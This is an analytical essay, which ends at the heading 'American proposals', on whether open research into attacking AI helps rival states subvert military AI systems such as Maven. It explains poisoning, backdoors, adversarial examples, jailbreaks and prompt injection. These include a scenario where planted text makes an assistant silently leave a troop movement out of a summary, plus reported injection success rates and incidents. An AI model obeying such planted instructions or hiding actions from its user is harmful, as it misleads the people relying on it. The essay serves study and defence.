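# Published research on attacking and reading AI models as counter-AI knowledge for rival states

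## What is counter-AI, and which published research is in dispute?

Counter-AI means deceiving, degrading or taking control of AI that someone else relies on, or preventing others from doing so. A former leader of digital transformation at the CIA, writing in The Cipher Brief, mostly uses the term to mean protecting a country's own systems, while an essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, uses it to mean breaking the adversary's. A *counter-AI operation* is an action by one state to deceive, degrade or take control of an AI system that another state relies on. It doesn't have to involve hacking. For example, an army could mark its vehicles with a pattern that makes an enemy drone's software classify them as civilian buildings. The *owner* of an AI system is the organisation that deploys it and depends on its output, so the US military is the owner of its targeting software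 even though private companies wrote it.

Much of the technique comes from open research. For more than a decade, university groups, AI companies and government laboratories have published ways to fool image classifiers, use prompts to get around chatbots' restrictions, plant hidden behaviour through training data, and read or alter a model's internal computations. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, gave the attacks a common vocabulary. People disagree about whether this research gives rival militaries and intelligence services something they can use or mainly helps those who have to defend the systems.

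### How a model works

*Hacking AI* (Lohn 2020), a primer for policymakers, explains that a model is a large set of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it data, and a training program adjusts the numbers until they capture the patterns in that data, whether or not developers want them. The learned numbers are the model's *weights*. Anyone who has them can run and inspect the model, so an engineer who copies a chatbot's weight files to another computer has copied the chatbot. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download. One example is Nemotron, from the chipmaker Nvidia.

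To deploy a model, the owner connects it to a larger system of sensors, databases, other models and people. Lohn's example is a driverless car in which one model analyses video, another handles radar or laser data, a third combines the two, and a human driver may overrule the result. Each use of a model is a query, in which the model computes an output from an input. Some owners keep updating the weights after deployment, while others freeze them. Many systems built on language models add *retrieval*, which means looking up documents when answering rather than learning them in training. For example, an analyst's AI assistant might search this morning's field reports before it replies.

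How much an outsider can do depends heavily on access. *White-box access* means having the model's weights, as anyone who has downloaded Nemotron does. *Black-box access* means only being able to send inputs and see outputs, as a ChatGPT subscriber can. Most *interpretability* research, which explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations, requires white-box access. A researcher might find a pattern of internal values that appears whenever a chatbot is about to refuse a request. *Activation steering* changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal values while it runs. Suppressing the refusal pattern, for example, could make the chatbot comply.

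### Where an outsider can touch it

Attackers can first interfere with a model through its training data. Most organisations rely partly on public or purchased datasets because collecting and labelling data is so expensive, according to Smith and Ingram's *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. This allows *data poisoning*, in which an attacker plants material in the training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. In one of Lohn's examples, an attacker circulates harmless code that resembles a planned piece of malware, and an antivirus model learns to treat both as safe.

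Poisoning can also install a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Smith and Ingram reproduce a 2017 experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a model mistook a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a yellow square on it. *LLM grooming* is a cruder method, used on a larger scale, of publishing material in bulk so that language models will learn or retrieve it. For example, a network of websites may carry the same false story on thousands of pages that hardly any human visits.

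Attackers also target the AI supply chain by tampering with the pre-trained models and software libraries that developers download, since developers seldom build everything themselves. Smith and Ingram recount that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, and that similar ones were still appearing there a year later. In late 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious file with the same name as a component used by PyTorch, a standard AI library. Because the names matched, the installation tool installed the fake instead of the real component, and the fake then collected usernames and files from the affected machines. Neither attack required knowing how a model computes. Smith and Ingram judge that an attacker who already has access to a network will often find such ordinary cyber methods more practical than the mathematical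 attacks in academic papers, which may fail outside the laboratory.

Those mathematical attacks mostly work through the model's inputs. An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a model give a wrong answer. Lohn made one from a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University. A common image classifier labelled the original a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After a series of changes that a person would struggle to notice, it labelled the building a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. Lohn used openly published techniques and free computing time. An attacker with the weights can calculate how a slight change to any pixel shifts the model's answer, and so find many tiny changes that add up to a wrong answer. An attacker with black-box access has to estimate those shifts from repeated queries.

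Language models accept instructions in ordinary words, which makes two further attacks possible that people often confuse. A *jailbreak* is an input that a user writes to get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by presenting a request for malware as a scene in a novel. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page with invisible text telling a summarising assistant to forward the user's email. Documents that the model retrieves are a natural place to hide them, and Smith and Ingram mention a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that made it possible to leak data through the documents it consulted.

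An intruder who reaches a model's weights can alter the model directly or copy it for study. Attackers who cannot reach the weights may work on a *surrogate model*, which they hold and use in place of the target. For example, someone planning to deceive a classified image-recognition model could practise on a downloaded one of similar design. Lohn describes how attackers can also build a close imitation of a model by recording enough of its inputs and outputs. A surrogate is useful only if attacks *transfer*, meaning that an attack built on one model also works against another. The attack using the doctored picture of Healy Hall would have transferred if the picture had also fooled a classifier that Lohn had not used.

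### What armed forces use now

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented case of commercial language models in a war. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The software company Palantir is the project's main contractor. The system gathers drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources in 2024. Vision models draw a box around a possible target, people check the label, an algorithm ranks the weapons that could hit the target, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

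Language models, which came later, let analysts ask questions in plain English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. Claude, from the American company Anthropic, was the first leading commercial model on US classified networks, and it performed these functions when the United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit in 38 days.

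Accounts of Claude's role differ. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used it, through Maven, to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes it as an add-on that helped to coordinate other modules and did not directly recommend targets. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Defense One's account fits the system's history better, because the parts that fuse data and assess strike damage are older than any language model. If it is right, an attack on the language model would distort the summaries and answers planners receive, while an attack on the vision models or the databases would affect the target list more directly.

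Bad data can lead to a deadly strike even when no enemy has tampered with it. On the first day, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people. The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base, and the Defense Intelligence Agency had apparently missed the fence that separated them years earlier. According to Defense One, planners working at Maven's speed did not catch the mistake.

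The models have changed since then. Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that by September 2026 the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, was saying that Maven had moved off Claude months before and that its users now had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. In October, Palantir's technology chief also named Google's models and open-weight models such as Nemotron, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Two weeks later, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, still thought it unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. Nemotron is especially relevant to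 counter-AI because a rival can download the same base model and study it at leisure.

Other states are building comparable systems. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) cites a Russian system for front-line decisions, a Chinese one that plans and coordinates mass air strikes, and Israel's Lavender, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza. Any of these could be the target of a counter-AI operation, so the attack literature is useful to American planners as well as worrying.

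### What the two sides say

People who worry about open publication point out that Lohn needed few resources to make a model classify a castle as a dinosaur. They argue that a foreign intelligence service has far more money and patience, and that every new paper saves it some research. Lohn adds that developers often cannot patch a flaw in a model the way they patch ordinary software, so a published weakness may stay useful to attackers for years.

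The reply is that capable rivals already know most of this. Lohn wrote in 2020 that attack code had "already proliferated widely". In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent showed on video that it could make a Tesla veer by attacking the car's machine-learning software, and Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes Chinese troops practising with decoys in the Gobi Desert. Defenders also need the papers. The former CIA official in The Cipher Brief wants owners to employ red teams, groups that attack a system on its owner's behalf with the techniques an enemy would use. There is a theory, older than AI, about whether publication helps defenders more than attackers.

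Both camps can be right about different papers. For a given publication to help a rival subvert a given system, three things have to hold:

1. The rival learns something from it that it did not already know.
2. The finding fits a system that the rival can reach.
3. The owner has not fixed the weakness by the time the rival acts.

As an illustration, if each of the three conditions held for half of all papers, independently of the others, one paper in eight would help. But the conditions are probably not independent. A weakness shared by every model of a certain type is more likely to apply to the target and is probably harder to fix, so the dangerous cases may be concentrated in a few very general findings.

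Reach is the easiest condition to misjudge. A foreign service cannot type questions into Maven, but it can query the commercial relatives of the models inside. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that adversaries don't need to breach Pentagon systems when publicly released models underpin them. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026) reports that an Iran-linked user tried to target US naval forces with Claude's help. The user was misusing a chatbot, not attacking an American AI system, but the case shows that a hostile user could access a model the Pentagon had also relied on. The military's copies differ somewhat from the public ones because vendors tune them for government use, and transfer is how well an attack developed on one version works on the other. A rival can also take a simpler route, through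 the data Maven takes in. It controls how its own vehicles look from above, and it can post on the social media that, Defense One suggests, may be among Maven's sources.

An owner can sometimes neutralise a flaw without changing the model. Lohn expects the best protection to come from the surrounding system, through redundant components and people who can intervene. These safeguards take time to design and test, and the Pentagon has left little time for either. Its January 2026 strategy requires adoption of new frontier models within 30 days of release. In May it raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, and Kane and Chaudhry write that evaluation staff and facilities did not increase to match. Rapid replacement has one defensive benefit, because an attack tuned to an older model may not work on its successor. But every model fails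 in its own way, as Scientific American notes of the move away from Claude, so operators who have spent months learning one model's errors have to start again with another's.

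## Is jailbreaking a chatbot the same as subverting a rival's military AI?

No, jailbreaking a chatbot to write malware is *misuse*, in which the attacker is the user and gets the model to do what he wants. A counter-AI operation is *subversion*. The user is the owner's own analyst or officer, who wants a correct answer, and the attacker is an outsider who controls only what the system sees or what it learned from. Subversion harms the people who rely on the model.

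Public debate often confuses jailbreaking a chatbot with subverting a rival's military AI. In June 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that AI companies must be careful about the "weaponization potential" of models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* (Stassis, 2026). He was talking about misuse, or what an enemy might do with an American model. Even if a company stopped every hostile user, an enemy might still plant a document that causes the company's model to mislead an American officer.

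| Attack | Who attacks | What the attacker controls | What the attacker wants | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The model's own user | The conversation | Help that the developer trained the model to refuse | Usually a third party, such as the malware's target |
| Prompt injection | An outsider | A document, web page or message that the model reads | A changed answer, or an action nobody requested | The user and the owner |
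| Adversarial example | An outsider | The appearance of an object or image | A misreading, such as a tank labelled as a truck | The owner, and anyone who acts on the error |
| Data poisoning | An outsider or a dishonest supplier | Part of the training data | A lasting fault, perhaps one that appears only with a trigger | Everyone who relies on the resulting model |

A jailbreak can help subvert a rival's system if the attacker becomes a user of it. For example, a spy with a login to a classified assistant might jailbreak it to reach documents above their clearance, though the spy's presence would be a bigger problem for the owner than the jailbreak.

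### A hostile user

The Iran-linked user's attempt to target US naval forces is a clear case of misuse. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the user had Claude help build a program that collected public information and tracked naval positions, and compiled the results into "targeting handbooks". The handbooks included names of US personnel taken from captions on military photographs, transponder identifiers for ships and aircraft, scripts for querying commercial satellite imagery, and a list of websites that revealed naval movements. The user also had Claude catalogue known vulnerabilities in shipboard satellite terminals, Cisco communications equipment and industrial controls.

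Anthropic banned the account and shared intelligence with governments. The company didn't identify the user or the ships (gCaptain, *Anthropic Says Iran-Linked Actor Used Claude to Compile U.S. Navy Targeting Data*, 2026), and it is unclear whether any Iranian operation used the material (IANS, *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases*, 2026). The press coverage is based on Anthropic's description of the incident.

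Anthropic doesn't mention a jailbreak in its description of the case. The user may not have needed one, because the information was public and a request to write a data-collection script looks ordinary. In another case in Anthropic's report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer. Its safeguards were less consistent when the developer split the work into smaller pieces across later sessions, a tactic people can think of without reading a research paper.

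Some states use jailbreaks. In September 2025, a group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state jailbroke Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. Published jailbreaks could plausibly help an operation like this. The attack was still misuse, because its victims were the organisations the group broke into, not people who depended on Claude's answers.

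### A planted document

Subversion might target an intelligence agency whose analysts start each day by asking an AI assistant what changed overnight along a disputed border. The assistant searches intercepted messages, field reports, captured papers and local news, then writes a one-page summary. A rival that is secretly moving a bridging unit towards the river could leave a document where the agency will probably collect it, perhaps on a laptop the rival expects to lose. The document would include an instruction to the model to leave the bridging unit out. If the model follows it, the analysts receive a fluent summary that covers everything except the bridging unit.

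For the rival to succeed, the agency has to collect the document, the assistant's search has to select it for that particular question, and the passage has to survive any scanning or translation. Then the model has to follow the passage, and the analyst has to miss the gap. The rival sees none of these steps and might learn the result only from whether anyone bombs the bridges, whereas a person trying to jailbreak a chatbot can read each reply and try again.

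Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does little to stop an attacker who asks it to leave something out of a summary. The request looks harmless, since users ask assistants for this all the time, and it is an attack only because of who made it.

The rival could instead use traditional military deception and plant a lie that might also fool a human reader, such as a fake order sending the unit somewhere else. An instruction addressed to the model would look suspicious to any human who saw it, so it works best when the system reads more than its operators can check.

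### Why prompt injection links the two

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's question and the retrieved documents as one run of text, with markers showing the source of each part. Developers train the model to put their rules above the user's wishes and to give retrieved documents no authority. But the model has learned this ranking only from examples, and it sometimes fails to follow it. In a jailbreak, the user's text overrides the developer's rules, while in a prompt injection, text in a document overrides the user's request. Prompt injection therefore uses much of the technique of a jailbreak, but its aim is subversion.

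In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) accept that some attack and defence methods are similar but call the two "fundamentally different problems with different threat models". The distinction is right about who needs protecting, but it matters less to an attacker looking for techniques to borrow.

Musser, Lohn and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) that fixing a learned weakness like this may require expensive retraining, which can also make the model worse at its ordinary work. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) reports research in which training on more prompt injections left agents easier to hijack, and suggests that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

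### How often injection works

Most measurements concern agents, which are models that can use tools to send email, run code or operate a browser. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a public competition in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attempts to get confidential information succeeded 7.8 percent of the time when participants asked directly and 29.8 percent when they worked through material that the agent read. For prohibited content, the rates were 4.8 and 15.9 percent. The models were more vulnerable to attacks through documents than to attacks by their own users, which is a problem for an intelligence agency because its agents may read documents written by a rival.

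A later competition more closely resembled the invented border case. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 participants attacked 13 models across 41 scenarios. An attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply showed no sign of it. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a marketing message contains instructions to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

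These participants had advantages a foreign service would lack. They could see the conversation before writing the injection and knew exactly which action they had to cause, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for a single attempt. But a state can make many attempts. If each planted document had a 0.5 percent chance of working, independently of the rest, 200 of them would give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and the assistant would fail to retrieve many of the documents.

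In the same competition, the 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded between 44 and 81 percent of the time against each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten the weakest open-weight model never worked on Opus 4.5. The sample is small, but it suggests that some injections exploit a weakness common to many language models, and that a rival could look for those injections by practising on public models, without access to the military system.

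Newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports Anthropic's result that no attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test, attackers succeeded 2.0 percent of the time after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for the earlier Opus 4.8. Results still depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface, the chance of a breach by the 200th attempt was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. A defence ministry can therefore infer little from a vendor's good browser test score about the security of an assistant connected to the ministry's own databases.

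In November 2026 Kurakin and colleagues tested whether the problem persisted. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent performs a task, such as booking a tutoring session, and an attacker tries to make it use an unrelated tool, such as one that records someone's vital signs. They chose mostly harmless goals so that a model would have to detect that the instruction came from someone with no right to give it, as the border assistant would have to, and couldn't pass merely by detecting danger. Teams of AI agents wrote candidate injections, scored them and shared notes.

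The teams beat even models that had looked robust in earlier tests, and every target became much less resistant when a more capable model ran the attack. Three Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, did especially badly. But the attacking agents received a score after every attempt, and Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the protections that surround Gemini in normal use. A foreign service attacking a closed network would get no scores and might face several layers of filters.

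### Injection outside the laboratory

Hidden instructions are already common on the web. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started with about 1.15 million suspicious pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. Three models voted on whether each page contained an attempt to redirect an agent, and the researchers kept 32,187 pages after removing duplicates, private information and doubtful cases. When replayed unchanged, the injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. When a program revised them using the target agent's responses, the average success rate rose to 78.79 percent. Some models also followed injections that they had correctly identified when asked to look for them.

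Criminals have already used prompt injection successfully. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group or individual who planted instructions in the automated system that an AI vendor used for evaluations. The system disclosed the vendor's credentials, including keys to several companies' models, and the attacker used the stolen keys to continue the attack. The same attacker then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, which the attacker never got. Apart from the motive, this resembles a counter-AI operation quite closely, since an outsider turned an AI system against the organisation that ran it. More such attacks are likely, because *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for them.

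An injection can also come from a service that an agent has good reason to contact. In December 2026 a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning text written for AI agents instead of normal results. Khandelwal (2026), in *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, reports that the text contained a request for the user's login name and network address, and for the agent's model, instructions, limits and available tools. An intelligence service preparing an attack would want much the same information. Alibaba Cloud admitted sending the text, called it a measure against automated abuse, and said it would stop. It blamed a high rate of requests, but the developer could trigger the response with a single request. There is no sign that any agent supplied the information, or that the Chinese state was involved.

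None of these incidents shows one state injecting instructions into another's military AI. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a victim might not know about the attack and would want to keep it secret if it did.

### Where the distinction gets blurred

Methods built for misuse can also be used for subversion. TAP, for example, searches for jailbreaks automatically. One model writes prompts, another scores the target's replies, and the program drops the weak prompts and develops the promising ones. *Divide and Inject* (2026), a study of agents handling email, GitHub and Slack, uses TAP, among other methods, to search for injections. The search needs a new goal and a new place to put the text, but otherwise works the same way. People also reuse ideas. Two of the most successful tactics in Dziemian and colleagues' competition were forms of persuasion that researchers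 had discussed years earlier.

Misuse can also produce knowledge useful for subversion. In one of Anthropic's cases, a Russian espionage operation that used Claude throughout its work stole the development kit for a military drone's vision system and spent several days taking it apart. Anthropic doesn't say whether the spies wanted to copy the system or fool it, and the stolen files could help with both.

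Refusals create a different overlap, because an enemy can exploit this safeguard against misuse. A model that declines to process dangerous-looking material will also decline for an analyst with a legitimate reason to read it. An enemy could therefore put alarming text in documents it expects to be captured, and the assistant might refuse to summarise them. This is a denial-of-service attack, which makes a system unavailable without breaking into it. A filter that discards suspected injections can be exploited in a similar way. An army could even add fake injections to its real orders so that the other side's filter would discard any captured copies.

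Tests suggest that this could work. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.1 to check pages for injections, it refused to judge between 25 and 30 percent of them. If those refusals count as alarms, its false alarm rate on clean web pages in their original HTML rises from 6.5 to 23.6 percent. GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged about one clean page in seven. A small detector that the researchers trained for the job wrongly flagged only 1.35 percent of clean HTML pages, so owners can reduce the problem. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of 19 models, found that injections hijacked 19.6 percent of attacked runs on average. They also made agents less useful at their assigned tasks, so an attacker who fails to control an agent may still slow it down.

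Vendors can loosen refusals for military customers, who routinely need to read about weapons. That should make it harder for a rival to deny service by using violent or dangerous text to trigger refusals. Looser refusals wouldn't help against fake prompt injections, because the military has to keep filtering for real ones.

### What restricting jailbreak papers would protect

If governments or journals restricted jailbreak papers, AI companies trying to control their own users would benefit most. Criminals and small groups without the skill to find new jailbreaks would have fewer to copy. A state service would lose some time. The restriction probably wouldn't have stopped the Iran-linked user, who, as far as anyone has reported, got help with public data just by asking for it.

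Military systems would gain much less. Their analysts aren't trying to jailbreak them, and an enemy could still plant a document, repaint a vehicle or contaminate training data. Withholding automated search tools would deny injection attackers something they could reuse, but researchers already hold many of these tools back. Kurakin and colleagues write that few teams release the code for attacks that adapt to their targets, because of legitimate concerns about misuse. They report that the one reproducible public tool they found rarely worked even on the previous generation of models. Their results suggest that a capable general-purpose model can do much of the searching, so a rival with such a model would depend less on published code.

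Restriction would hurt defenders, who need realistic attacks to find out whether their systems are safe. Kurakin and colleagues recount a 2025 study in which Nasr and others tested twelve defences against injection and other attacks. Pre-written attacks had succeeded almost 0 percent of the time, but attacks that could adapt succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. A defence ministry that knew only the pre-written attacks could have bought any of the twelve defences and wrongly believed it was protected.

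## How do militaries plan to attack each other's AI?

Chinese and American officers have both publicly argued for sabotaging the other side's AI. The Chinese military's exercises and purchases are harder to classify, because much of what they involve is deception of a kind that armies practised long before machine learning. One test is whether a method would also work on an enemy without AI. An inflatable gun passes this test because it can fool a human gunner. A backdoor works only in a trained model, and anyone planning to use one has probably learned about it from machine-learning research.

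### China's three targets

On 20 May 2025 PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), published 关注智能化战争中的反人工智能作战 by Kang Ruizhi and Li Shengjie. Morris, Gao and Wei (2025), in *PLA Watch #5*, translate the title as "Focusing on Counter-AI Operations in Intelligentized Warfare". "Intelligentized" is the PLA's word for warfare built around AI. They say Kang and Li expect the United States to depend heavily on AI in future wars and want the PLA to prepare ways to disrupt US algorithms and decisions. Defense One describes what is probably the same article, saying it divides the enemy's AI into data, algorithms and computing power and recommends attacking all three at once.

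An attack on data changes what the enemy's system takes in. Troops might coat a vehicle and fit it with emitters so that it mimics the radar return, heat and even engine vibration of a different vehicle. This is traditional deception, although a crew with a surrogate model, a stand-in for the enemy's, could test which coating works best. Troops might also feed the enemy junk or slip corrupted examples into its data. Corrupted examples count as data poisoning if they reach the training data, but are closer to ordinary false reports if they reach only the live feed.

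An attack on algorithms uses crafted inputs and logic tricks to exploit weaknesses in the model, which is close to what researchers mean by adversarial examples. PLA Daily also suggested breaking an AI's "reward" signals so that it wastes time on fruitless searches. Rewards are scores that some models learn from by trial and error. A model with frozen weights no longer learns from rewards, so this would work best on a system that keeps learning in the field, or perhaps on a planning program that scores its options as it runs. The PLA writers don't say which kind of system they would use it on.

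Computing power is the least novel of the targets. The PLA would bomb or hack data centres and their communication links, and fill the battlefield with electromagnetic noise to tie up the enemy's processors. None of this requires knowing how a model works. Attacking data centres also fits the PLA's existing theory of "system destruction warfare". *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains that this means paralysing an enemy by striking its critical points, such as sensors, communication networks and command systems.

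PLA Daily prints a good deal of speculation, and its articles aren't orders. The clearest Chinese borrowing from machine learning research is in a 2024 study by PLA researchers, which Defense One also describes. The study lists data pollution, "reversal", backdoor insertion and adversarial attacks as ways to disable an enemy's AI without physically destroying it. ("Reversal" may mean model inversion, which is reconstructing training data from a model's outputs.) These are standard categories in the open literature, and the PLA researchers are unlikely to have arrived at the same set independently, but they could have taken the whole list from a single survey article. Evidence that the PLA uses the research would need to be more specific, such as a test against a military classifier, reused attack code or a citation to a particular method, and Defense One reports none of these.

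Other PLA analysts describe future battles as algorithm against algorithm. They advise commanders to find out how the enemy's algorithms make decisions, scramble the signals that guide its drone swarms, and manoeuvre in ways its models haven't been trained to handle. A good commander could plan such manoeuvres without reading any research. But to find out how an enemy's algorithm makes decisions, the PLA would need either access to the algorithm or a good surrogate, and published work on surrogates and transfer could save it time.

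### Decoys at Zhurihe

The PLA's best-described rehearsal took place at night at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Blue force, which had AI-assisted targeting, fired on what it took to be the Red force's artillery and seemed to destroy it in waves. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the controllers stopped the exercise and announced that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units. The Red commander had scattered decoy guns across the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of troops and units. Blue revealed the positions of its own guns by firing at these decoys.

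Blue's AI performed badly, but nothing in Defense One's account suggests that Red knew or cared how it worked. A classifier that labels a convincing dummy gun as a gun is doing what its developers trained it to do. Unlike an adversarial example, a good decoy also fools people. The Zhurihe exercise is therefore evidence that the PLA practises against AI-assisted opponents, but it provides almost no evidence that the PLA has learned from papers on attacking models.

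Several other Chinese exercises and studies deal with resisting deception. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment mixed real and fake targets in its drills so that pilots had to tell them apart. A 2024 study described a way for underwater drones to ignore acoustic decoys when attacking a ship. In April 2025, PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in a model's training data. It recommended adding deception to simulations so that officers practise overruling bad advice.

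The PLA may struggle to notice when an enemy has fooled its AI, because it can't count on officers whose judgement it already doubts. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA values AI decision aids partly because it sees them as compensating for weaknesses in its officer corps. Morris and colleagues report that PLA writers also admit some officers struggle with too much information or rely too heavily on automated systems. These weaknesses would make the PLA an attractive target for the methods it recommends using against others.

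Peter W. Singer and Tye Graham, who wrote the Defense One article, think the Chinese training draws on lessons from Ukraine, where sensors cover the battlefield and deception has become more important. This doesn't show that Russia or Ukraine has deceived machine vision. When a drone hits a decoy, an outside observer usually can't tell whether it fooled the software or a human pilot watching the video feed, since the same decoy can fool both. PLA researchers are studying the war. Morris and colleagues list three of their papers on it, but the abstracts deal with drone operations and command systems and don't mention fooling image recognition.

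### What the PLA asks companies for

Purchasing documents are better evidence of a military's intentions than essays, because the military has set aside money for what it requests. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals (public invitations to bid) that the PLA issued between January 2023 and December 2024. They read a large subset closely, focusing on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting.

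Many of the targeting requests are for AI that is harder to fool. One is for better recognition of camouflaged people. Others are for software that helps missiles tell targets from background clutter, or that combines satellite, radar and video data. Combining sensors is a sensible defence against a decoy that looks right to a camera but gives off no heat, though a decoy maker can add a heater.

The requests for psychological warfare are more aggressive, but most are aimed at people. The PLA wanted an "intelligent deepfake system" that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a searchable library of fakes, and replace people's faces in videos. Another request was for four deepfake detectors and three datasets for testing them. A third was for a platform to simulate social engineering, or manipulating people into giving up secrets or access. All of these use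 machine-learning research, but not research on attacking models. They could still become part of a counter-AI operation if, for instance, a faked video reached an enemy system that summarises footage automatically.

Probasco and colleagues describe no targeting or psychological-warfare requests for poisoned training data, backdoors or adversarial examples. This is only weak evidence that the PLA isn't pursuing them, because the study covers unclassified documents that the PLA published to attract companies outside the traditional defence industry. A military that planned to poison an American dataset would be unlikely to advertise for bidders. Most of the requests also had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, so they look more like experiments than weapons programmes.

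The documents reveal more about how somemight attack the PLA's AI. The PLA has asked for systems that search news, social media and business data to predict social unrest and political tension. It has also asked for a system in which several large models would work together on text, speech, images and video from news and government sources. As with Maven, a foreign intelligence service could get material into such systems just by publishing it.

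### Chinese companies

Singer and Graham also describe Chinese companies that sell what they call counter-AI products. These products divide quite neatly into those that would be useful against an enemy without AI and those that would not.

| Company | What it sells | Useful against an enemy without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Huaqin Technology | Camouflage against radar, infrared and ordinary cameras | Yes |
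| Yangzhou Spark | Camouflage nets and suits, stealth coatings, smoke generators, signature simulators | Yes |
| JX Gauss | Full-size inflatable radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts | Yes |
| Chengdu M&S Electronics | False radar targets, decoy rounds, simulators that replay hostile signals | Yes |
| Balu Electronics | Simulators for communications jamming | Yes |
| Tencent Cloud | Attack testing for large models, and tools that block prompt injection, tainted data and leaks | No |
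| Qi'anxin | Simulated attacks on models, and monitoring of their inputs and outputs | No |
| RealAI | RealSafe, which automatically builds test cases meant to fool a model | No |

The three software companies' products are the clearest sign of attack research in Chinese commercial use because, unlike camouflage and jamming equipment, they would have no buyers without machine learning. The companies sell them for defence, but Singer and Graham argue that the tools also sharpen the skills needed to attack an opponent's algorithms. That seems right, since a program that automatically looks for inputs that fool one model can often do the same to another. The same is true of any Western company's red-teaming tools, though, and Defense One doesn't report that the PLA has bought the Chinese tools for attacks.

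AI can also improve old forms of deception, even when the target uses no AI. According to Chinascope's English summary, a People's Daily article of 1 January 2026 on AI in electronic warfare recommends AI-generated decoys, frequency hopping and back-up communication links. It concludes that intelligent electronic warfare is moving from theory to deployment. An AI-generated decoy may be much more convincing than a hand-made one, but designing it doesn't require knowing how the enemy's model fails.

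### American proposals

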